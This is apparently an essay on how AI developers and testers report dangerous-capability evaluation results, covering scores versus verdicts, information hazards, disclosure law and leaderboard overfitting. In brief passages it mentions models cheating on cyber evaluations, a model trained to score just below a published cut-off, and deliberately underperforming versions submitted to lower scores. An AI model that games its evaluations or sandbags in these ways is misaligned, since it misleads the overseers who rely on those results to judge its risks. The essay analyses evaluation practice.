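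METR published both a verdict and numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the verdict was better supported than any of the numbers. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have thought the model weaker than Mythos Preview, and one who saw only "over 270 hours" would have thought it an enormous advance. METR's evidence supported neither conclusion. But publishing only the verdict would have hidden that METR's main test of autonomous work had failed to give a usable result, which anyone relying on the verdict would want to know.

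Other testers have the same problem. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but people have to mark them, and two markers may disagree, so the scores may need wider intervals even when the tasks aren't saturated.

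### Choosing between a score, an interval and a bound

An exact score is most useful when a model both succeeds and fails at a fair share of the tasks, and when the choice of scoring rule makes little difference. Other models can then score higher or lower, so readers can compare a series of models. Testers should still give the number of attempts, as AISI did when it wrote "6 of 10" and not just "60%".

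When there are few tasks or attempts, the interval deserves as much prominence as the score. METR reported a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of "between 75m and 350m", with a best estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, alongside its conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement. Someone who thinks serious danger begins at 40 hours can see that even the top of the interval, just under 6 hours, is far below that, so the exact value hardly matters for their decision.

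An interval can also show that a result is too uncertain to place above or below a threshold. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If a company set its threshold at double the earlier rate, "1.9" alone would suggest that the result was just below it, but the interval extends well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

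Sometimes the choice of method changes the result more than chance does, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An interval calculated under only one method is then too narrow. Testers can publish the result under each reasonable method and say which one they normally use.

Reporting a bound is appropriate when a model has solved nearly all the hardest tasks. To interpret it, readers need to know how long those tasks were, how many there were, and how many the model failed. Even with these details, a bound can't show how fast models are improving. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber test. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as having expected the test "to remain a challenge for much longer". Two models have now solved it every time, so their success rates can't show which is better, or whether a third model is better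 than both.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and both have a perfect record on the range, but they differ in time and cost. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with the newer model.

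## Whether exact scores would help someone cause harm

The security argument for coarse reporting is that a detailed account of what a model can do might help someone use it to cause harm. Criminals can read AISI's figures on what a GPT-6.2 Astra attack costs as easily as defenders can. The argument is much stronger for some details than others. An attacker could copy a full description of how testers got a model to break into a network, but it is hard to see how a score of 58% would help them.

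### How true information can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads to people who could use it to do harm. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes just seeing that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, makes people more likely to try it and succeed.

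An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods and has to search for a good one. A publication that singles out a few especially powerful methods saves them much of that search.

A score is not a data hazard, since it contains no instructions. It could be an idea hazard when a model does something for the first time, such as taking over a simulated network from start to finish. It could also be an attention hazard, because it could draw attention to a model. But a verdict can do both just as well. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, any criminal who looked up the definition learned that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems. A verdict that a model can help novices make a biological weapon would probably attract more people who want to cause harm than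 a score of 58% on a benchmark few people have heard of. Coarsening therefore gives little protection against attention hazards.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

In his paper, Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not try to work out how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of publishing.

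### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The most specific guidance on what to publish is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. It covers only biology, draws on discussions with experts, and describes the "preliminary thinking" of the Forum's member companies.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, models tested, example tasks, accuracy on benchmarks, human baselines, general risk level, limitations |
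| 2 | Trusted officials, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, elicitation methods |
| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators or government agencies | Ways to exploit a particular model, details of training data, private question sets |

A full threat model describes step by step how someone might use an AI model to cause a disaster, so the Forum has a clear reason to restrict it.

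The Forum puts accuracy scores in the public tier, even for private question sets. It wants developers to publish full results on public benchmarks, and it doubts that publishing human baselines would add to the risk. It also recommends reporting the general risk level both with and without safeguards. A developer that publishes only a verdict on biology is therefore withholding more than this association of AI companies recommends by default. Google published no CBRN score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had placed the model below its alert threshold.

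Detailed interpretation is in the second tier, which makes verdicts harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish the results that would rule a capability in or out, and the Forum might count some of that as interpretation. Developers could satisfy both by separating the general reasoning from the dangerous specifics. Stating that "a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level ability" helps readers without helping attackers. An explanation of which laboratory problems the model gets wrong, and why, could help both.

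The Forum also has experts review its own papers on AI and biology before it publishes them, according to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page.

### What readers can infer from silence

The tiers are defaults. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the right tier may depend on the result for eight of the 18 kinds of information on its list, including the general findings.

Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such a report contains less information that needs to be kept private, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level.

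It is sensible to publish scores for models that lack a dangerous ability and to withhold them for models that have it, but doing both makes a missing score evidence of danger. Suppose a company publishes biology scores for 90% of its models that lack such an ability and for only 20% of those that have it. If it releases a new model with neither a score nor a verdict, a reader who had put the chance that the model has the ability at 30% should now put it at 77%.

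Withholding scores is weaker evidence if the company often does so for other reasons. If it also withholds scores for half its harmless models, because of limited staff time or legal caution, the reader's estimate should rise only to 41%. Readers therefore can't conclude much from Google's decision to publish cyber scores for Gemini 3 Pro but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When the company does announce that a model is above the threshold, readers learn little more from the fact that the score is missing. A gap in a detailed report is more of a problem. If a developer gives results for nine stages of a project and leaves out the tenth, a reader who wants to cause harm has a good idea which stage to look into.

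A developer can prevent this by deciding before the test which items it will publish and keeping to that decision whatever the result. It must then withhold some harmless results or publish some worrying ones. If it instead withheld scores only when they were worrying, the public would also stop receiving them just as a model became dangerous, and could no longer see how fast the next models were improving.

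### What each detail would give away

Anyone can learn a good deal about a released model by using it, so the risk of publishing a detail depends on how much it adds to what a harmful actor could find out alone in a few days.

A single overall score gives very little help to someone trying to cause harm. If a model called Larch answers 58% of the virology questions on a test correctly, he learns that it is often right, but not which of its answers to trust, and the score doesn't improve its advice. He probably already knows which models are strongest, because companies advertise their scores on ordinary benchmarks. The exception would be a score showing that an obscure model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous.

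Scores for each step of a task are much more useful to someone planning harm than an average is. Suppose his project has five stages, and he has a 50% chance of completing each one without help. A model raises this to 80% for four of the stages, but at the fifth it gives confident bad advice that lowers his chance to 20%. If he follows the model throughout, he has an 8% chance of finishing the project. If he learns from published scores to ignore it at the fifth stage, his chance rises to 20%. He couldn't learn this from an average, such as the 22 of 32 steps that AISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview, because it doesn't show how reliable the model is at any particular step.

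A ranking of models by ability mostly repeats what is already clear from the market. It becomes more dangerous when it also covers safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that o1 and GPT-4o had similar knowledge of chemistry, but that GPT-4o refused openly dangerous requests far less often, so someone seeking harmful help would have known to try GPT-4o first. The Forum asks evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are both good at producing harmful information and badly protected. It would still name a model that is already publicly available, since outside security experts could then help fix the problem.

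In May 2024, the UK institute published its first results for five models under the names red, purple, green, blue and yellow, as Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported. This prevented attackers from using the results to choose a model, but it also left customers unable to tell which models to avoid.

The cut-off is close to harmless. Nobody gets nearer to making a weapon by knowing that a company investigates further when a model scores 60%. Combined with a verdict, the cut-off does put a limit on the score, but this is a concern only if the score itself is dangerous. (A developer could also train a model to land just below a published cut-off, which would make the test less honest without helping an attacker.)

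Publishing a list of failed tasks could help someone cause harm mostly by revealing the tasks themselves. A good question about a hazardous experiment may describe the problem that defeats most beginners, so the question can be more dangerous than any model's answer. The Forum recommends publishing harmless example tasks and keeping hazardous ones in the second or third tier. A developer could identify the failed tasks only by number, but then outsiders would learn little more than from the total.

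The elicitation method is the most useful item to an attacker, who can copy it. If testers doubled a model's score with special software and carefully written instructions, anyone who had these would get the same improvement. Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put methods in the public tier. It suggests that developers could instead publish the number of hours spent, or a general principle such as the use of tools. If the method exploits a flaw in a particular model, the Forum would keep it private until the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

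Attackers and honest readers both want to know how the developer elicited the model's capabilities. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a test done with too little effort. But a developer can publish the score and still keep the method secret.

### Biology, cyber and autonomy

The case for withholding detail is strongest in biology, because an engineered disease could kill a great many people and because a beginner who asks a model about a laboratory procedure may not know whether the answer is right until weeks of work have failed. Experts who grade the model's answers know at once. If they publish which kinds of advice were reliable, the beginner can use their results in place of checks he could not easily make himself. Overall accuracy on multiple-choice questions would help him very little with this, but detailed results from an uplift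 study or a series of open-ended questions might help him a lot.

In cyber security, an attacker can build a practice network, run the model against it and see within hours whether it gets in. Published scores save the attacker some time and money, but defenders probably gain more from them. For example, the NCSC's forecast of when open models will match Astra relied on a lag that AISI had measured. Even Irregular's finding that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets helps defenders more, because it shows them that hardening still works, while attackers would look for easier targets anyway.

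The serious hazard in cyber reports comes from describing specific flaws. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in real software during a test, a description of it could help attackers until the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. The tester can immediately publish how many flaws the model found and publish the descriptions later.

Scores for autonomous work, such as METR's time horizons, would help an attacker even less. Someone who wanted AI agents to run a fraud unattended might choose the model with the longest horizon, but he could probably guess which it was. Rival developers' reactions may be a greater worry. Bostrom's categories also include the competitiveness hazard, in which a competitor becomes stronger by learning something. A company that learned that a rival's model could do much of the work of building its successor might hurry its own research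 and cut back on safety testing. It would probably react the same way to a verdict that the rival had crossed a threshold for self-improvement, so publishing only the verdict would not help much.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all of this is expert judgment and plausible reasoning. The Forum's brief doesn't cite a case in which a published score helped someone cause harm. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because an attacker who chose a model after reading its scores would have no reason to say so and might have chosen the same model anyway. The companies behind the brief also have commercial reasons to keep results private, so it is more striking that they put accuracy in the public tier.

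The UK government's AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has given only general reasons for withholding information. It kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and it planned to publish selected results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. After a year in which the institute tested 16 models, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that it could not release everything because the results "often contain sensitive material". They did not explain what made a result sensitive. A security body may have good reason not to explain this, but outsiders then cannot judge whether it is being too cautious.

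The institute's later publications are better evidence of what it considers safe to publish. After its colour-coded results of 2024, it published figures for AI models in general, such as a success rate of around half on apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier, as Computer Weekly reported. By 2026 it was publishing named models' success rates on its cyber ranges, and sometimes their times and costs. It evidently does not consider a named model's score on a cyber range too dangerous to publish.

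### Nuclear tests reported as ranges

For decades, the United States published ranges instead of exact figures for the yields of many of its nuclear tests. A test's yield is the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The country carried out 1,054 tests between 1945 and 1992.

The Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) lists the yield ranges. From 1964 to early 1976, they were usually "less than 20", "20 to 200" and "200 to 1,000" kilotons. After March 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, they were usually "less than 20", "less than 150" and "20 to 150". For a few tests, officials wrote only "slight" or "very slight". The department explains that the wording depended on that year's information policy, much as the meaning of an AI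 company's levels depends on the current version of its framework.

A single range could cover very different explosions. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of the Yields of 11 Nuclear Tests* later gave exact figures for some 1960s tests of peaceful uses. Dub had a yield of 11.7 kilotons and Templar 0.37. Both fall in the "less than 20" range, although Dub was about 32 times as powerful.

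Outsiders could often do better than the official range. The government kept most yields at its Nevada site secret but announced the depths of nearly all the explosions there. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, noticed that engineers usually buried larger devices deeper, according to a simple rule:

depth in feet = 450 × cube root of the yield in kilotons

A device at 1,350 feet would therefore have a yield of about 27 kilotons. The tests with published yields suggested a multiplier between 400 and 450, and at 400 the same device would have a yield of 38 kilotons. Either figure is much more precise than "20 to 150". The engineers did not always follow the rule, so Evernden and Marsh did not claim an accurate yield for each test. But the overall pattern of their estimates for 1980 to 1984 was very similar to a curve that a weapons scientist had drawn from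 the actual yields. They even used such patterns to draw conclusions about how the two countries designed their warheads.

Seismologists could also estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of the waves it sent through the ground. In 1988 the Americans and the Soviets measured two explosions together, one in each country, to try out ways to check the treaty limit. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used seismic records to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test, very close to the measurements made at the site. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, which gives a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons.

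To calibrate these estimates for Nevada, seismologists could use yields that the government had declassified, so each exact figure it released made the secret ones easier to estimate. For Soviet tests, they had to correct for different rock, which weakened the waves less. The Nevada formula gives a yield of about 630 kilotons for a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.2. The correction that the US government adopted in 1977 reduces this to about 355, more than twice the treaty limit. The larger correction that Evernden and Marsh defended reduces it to about 173, close enough to the limit for small errors to explain the difference. According to them, the Reagan administration based its claims of Soviet cheating on the correction that was too small. Outsiders estimating a company's secret scores from a badly calibrated public benchmark could make the same kind of false accusation.

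Secrecy worked better for small explosions that the government did not announce. In January 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests* reported seismic evidence of 71 of them. According to Norris and Cochran's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (1994), outsiders had already detected 111 of the 204 secret tests when the government disclosed them in December 1993, but had missed the other 93.

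AI differs from this precedent in two ways. Knowing a bomb's yield didn't give anyone access to the bomb, but someone who reads that a model is good at cyber attack may be able to rent it the same day. Outsiders can also detect an explosion from thousands of kilometres away because it shakes the ground, whereas a test inside a company leaves nothing for them to measure.

Once a company has released a model, capable attackers can test it themselves, so withholding the score doesn't keep it from them. Before release, the score is much easier to keep secret, but few attackers can use the model. The most likely exception is a foreign intelligence service deciding which model to steal, and a verdict of "Critical" would probably be enough to help it choose.

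## Commercial secrecy, protection of tests and developers' incentives

A benchmark score gives an attacker very little help, but it might help a competitor. Testers also need to keep their questions secret, because a model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. A company may also withhold a score only because it makes the model look dangerous. Outsiders who see only a verdict can't tell which of these is the reason the score was withheld.

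### What a rival could learn

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that detailed information about a model can expose design and training choices that competitors could steal. For example, a tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to infer its size and architecture. Testers who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another, but a score such as 58% reveals neither this know-how nor how the model was designed and trained.

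Publishing a score months before a model's launch could show rivals how strong the model is and what they have to beat. But companies usually publish model reports around release, when rivals can try the model themselves. The concern is more serious for models a company uses only internally.

A score could also hint at the company's elicitation methods. For example, Google's score for one model on AI research tasks rose almost fivefold when Google gave the model several attempts per task. A rival who sees such a gap learns that a method works, but not how to carry it out. The company can avoid giving this hint by publishing only the higher score.

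Finally, a series of scores shows how fast a company is improving. Rivals can already see much of this in product announcements, where Google, for example, gave exact cyber scores for its two Gemini 4 models. Google also published machine-learning research scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but withheld Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on weapons and cyber attack. Research ability is probably what interests a competing AI company most, so Google would more likely have withheld the research scores if it had mainly been worried about competitors.

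Companies choose which commercial benchmarks to announce, however, and a dangerous-capability test may measure something that none of those benchmarks cover. The case for secrecy is strongest for figures about the company itself. If Google disclosed the share of its research now done by AI, rivals would learn something about its productivity that they couldn't learn by testing its models.

Charnock and colleagues also mention that a developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. A company may well care more about this than about rivals, but a bad result isn't a trade secret just because it is embarrassing.

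### What the law lets developers leave out

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The section doesn't mention scores or explicitly require a verdict. A sentence saying that the model is below the company's threshold would probably count as a summary of the results. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

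Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the full text for five years. These safeguards may not help much with scores because, on a plain reading, they apply to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer that never put the score in its summary arguably hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

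California's (2025) ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is more useful to readers. A company that announced "below" after its own process had found "above" would risk a penalty, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also penalizes companies that fail to comply with their own safety frameworks.

The EU separates what officials see from what the public sees. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act, must send the Commission's AI Office a report containing "all results of model evaluations" relevant to understanding the risks. They must also explain how they scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human baselines and other versions of the model. The report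 includes at least five random samples of the model's work on each relevant test, an account of the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Companies may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The public gets a summarised version, with "high-level descriptions" of the results, only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove material to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep their safeguards effective. Unlike California's law, the measure on publication doesn't require them to explain what they removed. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's criteria for being at least as safe as an earlier one.

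A European company could therefore publish no scores while the AI Office had all of them. The office's access only helps the public if it has enough skilled staff to notice a bad verdict. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter were concerned about staffing and, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

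New York's law gives readers little that California's doesn't. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the law's required transparency reports as identical to California's, so New York also requires summaries. An earlier draft required outside audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that lawmakers dropped that requirement.

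Illinois also asks for summaries, but they must be machine-readable to make companies' claims easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Independent audits begin in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that companies must publish a redacted version of each audit report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. The state's attorney general and emergency agency also get only the redacted version, whereas the EU's AI Office sees nearly everything.

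None of these four sets of rules requires developers to publish a score, and none prevents them from publishing one.

### Protecting the hidden questions

Testers have a better reason than companies to limit what they release. If a developer can repeatedly submit a model to a secret test and see an exact score each time, the developer can gradually fit the model to the questions without reading them.

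Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Contestants submit answers to a set of questions, and a public leaderboard shows how many they got right. Suppose every answer is yes or no, and a contestant submits hundreds of lists of random guesses. Some lists will score slightly above half by luck. The contestant keeps those lists and, for each question, submits the answer most of them give. Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance, so the majority answers are right more often still, and the contestant climbs the leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject.

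In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated this attack on 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. An ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the contestant's ability, as he did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

They proposed a leaderboard that works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step, such as 5 percentage points.
2. When a new result arrives, the organiser compares it with the contestant's best published score.
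3. If the new result is better by more than the step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old score again.

With a step of 5 points, a contestant can see the score change only about 20 times, however often he submits. Most of the random lists submitted in the attack would get the same score as before, so he couldn't tell which ones were more accurate by chance.

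On an ordinary leaderboard, the error this attack can produce grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes it ten times as large. For a test with 4,000 questions, the upper limit on the error that Blum and Hardt prove for the Ladder grows by only about 13% over the same range. They also designed a version that sets its own step, publishing a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two results.

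Blum and Hardt then applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs. The rankings hardly changed. Contestants had overfitted little in that competition, so the experiment shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but it doesn't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) concludes that something like the Ladder is inevitable, but also finds that a contestant can weaken its protection by holding several accounts, because the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that entered every version of its model as a new contestant would have the same effect.

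### Where the Ladder fits dangerous-capability tests

The Ladder would suit an outside tester that keeps a large set of secret questions and lets developers submit successive versions of a model. The tester could report only large changes to the developer and the public.

Most dangerous-capability testing works differently, because developers run many of the tests themselves and see every result. The Ladder protects a test by limiting what the developer learns, so publishing only a verdict doesn't stop developers from fitting a model to the questions. Members of the public don't submit models, so they can't misuse an exact score in this way. A rival could in principle learn from published scores, but it would get only one score per model, and the attack needs hundreds of scores.

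The tests are also much smaller. On a 48-question test, the standard error of the difference between two similar models is about 7 points, so the version of the Ladder that sets its own step would never show progress for the hypothetical Elm models, which scored 55%, 57%, 59% and 61%. With a fixed step of 5 points, they would appear as 55%, 55%, 55% and 60%, as if they had improved only once. The Ash models, which gained 15 points with each release, would appear exactly as they were. Because the Ladder publishes scores, though in coarse steps, it preserves far more of a trajectory than a verdict does.

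Contestants always want a higher score, but a developer whose model is tested for dangerous capabilities may want a lower one. The Ladder never lowers a published score, which would stop a developer from lowering its score by submitting a weak or deliberately underperforming version. The same rule would also hide real improvements in safety, because a company that removed dangerous biology from its training data would still have its old, higher score published.

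Secret questions are more likely to leak as text than through a published score. A developer that runs an outside test on its own computers can read the questions, and any example a tester publishes may end up in training data. Withholding the score does not prevent either kind of leak. The EU code suggests separating test data from training data and respecting canary strings, which are marker texts that help developers find test material and leave it out of training.

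### Why silence should look bad

The remaining reason for a coarse report is that the exact result is unwelcome. The economists Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), both found that buyers should assume the worst when a seller knows a product's quality but doesn't disclose it.

Suppose many companies each have a model that falls below a danger threshold, by margins spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. Each company benefits when readers believe its margin is large. If every company stays silent, readers assume the average margin, 50, so companies with margins above 50 do better by publishing. Readers then know that the silent companies have margins between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Now every company above 25 wants to publish, and the estimate for the rest falls to 12.5. This continues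 until every company except the one with the smallest margin has a reason to publish.

The argument holds only if readers know that the company has a result, publication costs nothing, readers can trust a published figure, and everyone agrees on which results are good. The last condition often fails for AI. A high score at finding software flaws may attract customers and worry regulators, so a company that withholds its score could be hiding a low one from customers or a high one from regulators.

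*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that a company may withhold a respectable result if publishing it would do harm, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose the harm is equivalent to losing 20 points of margin. A company with a margin of 40 would be left with the equivalent of 20 if it published. If it stayed silent, readers would assume a margin of 20, the average of everything from 0 to 40. The two choices are equally good at 40, so companies above 40 publish and those below don't. Readers can no longer assume that a silent company has the smallest possible margin, because a company with a margin of 35 would also stay silent.

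This gives companies with bad results a reason to exaggerate how commercially sensitive scores are. If readers believe that publication does commercial harm of 20, they will estimate a silent company's margin at 20, even if it is actually 5. If they believe it does almost no harm, they will assume that the margin is close to zero. Rivals can already learn most of what they would learn from an overall score, so readers should be sceptical when a company that publishes dozens of commercial scores calls this one too sensitive.

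### Why companies speak in ranges

A company's own estimate of overall risk is harder to check than a test score. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that if nobody can verify a speaker's statements, and the speaker wants the listener to believe something slightly different from the truth, the speaker can credibly give only ranges.

Suppose a company wants readers to think that its margin is 5 points larger than it is, but no more than that, because a bigger exaggeration would embarrass it later. If readers believed its exact claims, it would report a margin of 40 as 45. Readers would learn to subtract 5, the company would add another 5, and so on, until readers could no longer infer anything about the margin from an exact claim.

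In Crawford and Sobel's model, the company can still honestly choose among three ranges, 0 to 13, 13 to 47, and 47 to 100. Suppose its margin is 40 and it wants readers to believe 45. Readers will assume 30 if it names the middle range, which is 15 below its target, and about 73 if it names the top range, which is 28 above it. The company therefore does better by truthfully naming the middle range. If it wanted readers to overestimate by 25 points or more, no statement of this kind would be credible.

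The range for the safest AI models is the widest, which resembles OpenAI's "not High", but this doesn't show that OpenAI chose its levels for this reason, and the company gave a different one. The theoretical model applies better to phrases such as "low" and "very low" risk, where readers can't check a more precise claim. It doesn't justify withholding test scores, because an auditor can confirm that an AI model got 28 of 48 questions right.

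### When coarse grades tell readers more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, make the best economic case for publishing less detail. They consider an independent certifier that wants to inform the public but can only grade those who choose to bear the cost of applying. Exact grades discourage applicants of middling quality, since a mediocre grade isn't worth the cost. A coarse grade puts them in the same group as better applicants, so more of them apply. The public loses detail about some applicants but learns something about others who would have stayed away. The paper shows that the best coarse scheme can leave the public less uncertain overall, and that in some cases pass or fail works best.

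In the same example, suppose that companies know their own margins and have to pay to take an outside test. The table shows the average squared error, which is the squared difference between readers' estimate of a company's margin and its true margin, averaged over all companies. If readers had no information, it would be 833.

| Cost of taking part | What the tester publishes | Who takes part | Average squared error |
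|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Exact margin | 40 and above | 53 |
| 20 | 20 to 50, then ranges of 10 points | 20 and above | 33 |
| 20 | Pass at 50 | 50 and above | 208 |
| 45 | Exact margin | 90 and above | 608 |
| 45 | Pass at 50 | 50 and above | 208 |

When taking part costs 20, a company with a margin of 25 would refuse a test whose exact score is published, because it would be left with only 5. It would accept a test reported in ranges, because readers would assume a margin of 35, leaving it with 15 after the cost, compared with the 10 they would assume if it stayed away. A single pass mark is much worse than exact publication at this cost, but much better at a cost of 45, when only the top tenth of companies would accept exact scores.

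These schemes work only if companies expect one another to take part. If nobody took the pass-or-fail test, readers would assume a margin of 50 for every company, and no company would pay 45 to raise that to 75.

The result also depends on who sets the grades. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier chooses ranges to inform the public, but a developer grading its own model may choose them to look good. Coarse grades also lose this advantage when testing is compulsory, because companies cannot opt out.

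### Voluntary testing

Charnock and colleagues point out that developers often submit to outside testing that no law requires. A tester that publishes unflattering scores risks losing access to the next model, so it might get more companies to cooperate by offering to publish only ranges.

Publishing exact scores doesn't seem to have driven leading developers away from government testing so far. AISI published Claude Mythos Preview's results on a simulated attack in April 2026 and tested a newer version of the same model within a month. These companies have strong reasons to cooperate with governments and may see impressive scores as good publicity. A smaller company with weaker safeguards might refuse to have exact scores published, so ranges would be most useful for persuading developers that currently publish nothing to take part.

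Voluntary testing can also limit testers' access. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a tester accepts a short testing period to get any access at all, a low score may mean only that the tester ran out of time, and reporting the score more precisely would not fix that.

Silence is also easier to excuse when companies can choose whether to test. Suppose half the companies in the example have no result, their models are otherwise similar, and publishing is free. Readers can't tell a company that never tested from one that is hiding a bad result. Companies that did test then stay silent if their margin is below about 41, because readers assume a margin of about 41 for any company that says nothing. Readers have the same problem with DeepSeek, which has said nothing about biological tests of R1.

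A duty to publish results doesn't fully solve this if companies can avoid that duty by not testing. California's law covers assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so a developer that promises fewer tests has fewer results to summarise. Readers would learn more if companies listed the tests they ran, even without the scores, because a missing result could then be treated as a decision to withhold it.

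### Cut-offs that move

A verdict is much weaker evidence if the company chose the cut-off after seeing the result. Suppose a model scores 62% and the company then sets the cut-off at 65%. It can truthfully report "below". If readers know that the company could have chosen any cut-off from 55% to 70%, they learn only that the score was under 70%.

A company may have honest reasons to move a cut-off, such as finding that a test was too easy to be good evidence about real attacks. But it is more likely to look for faults in a test when it dislikes the result. If it publishes the score with the old and new cut-offs, readers can allow for this by applying the old one themselves.

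Legal rules cover only some of these changes. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework within 30 days. That would include a rewritten capability threshold, but perhaps not a new cut-off for a single test if the cut-off appears only in an internal document. The EU code requires signatories to keep a changelog and to confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but a company may already have most of its test results by then.

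Penalties can also encourage vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that breaks its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to catch a company breaking a promise to strengthen its safeguards at a score of 60% than a promise to consider stronger safeguards "as appropriate". Many frameworks contained such vague language before the law took effect, so the law didn't create the problem, but it gives companies little reason to write more precise rules.

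### Results near the line

A cut-off makes small score changes near it very valuable to a company. If the cut-off is 60%, lowering a score from 40% to 20% doesn't change the verdict, but lowering it from 61% to 59% could allow the company to release a model sooner or with cheaper safeguards.

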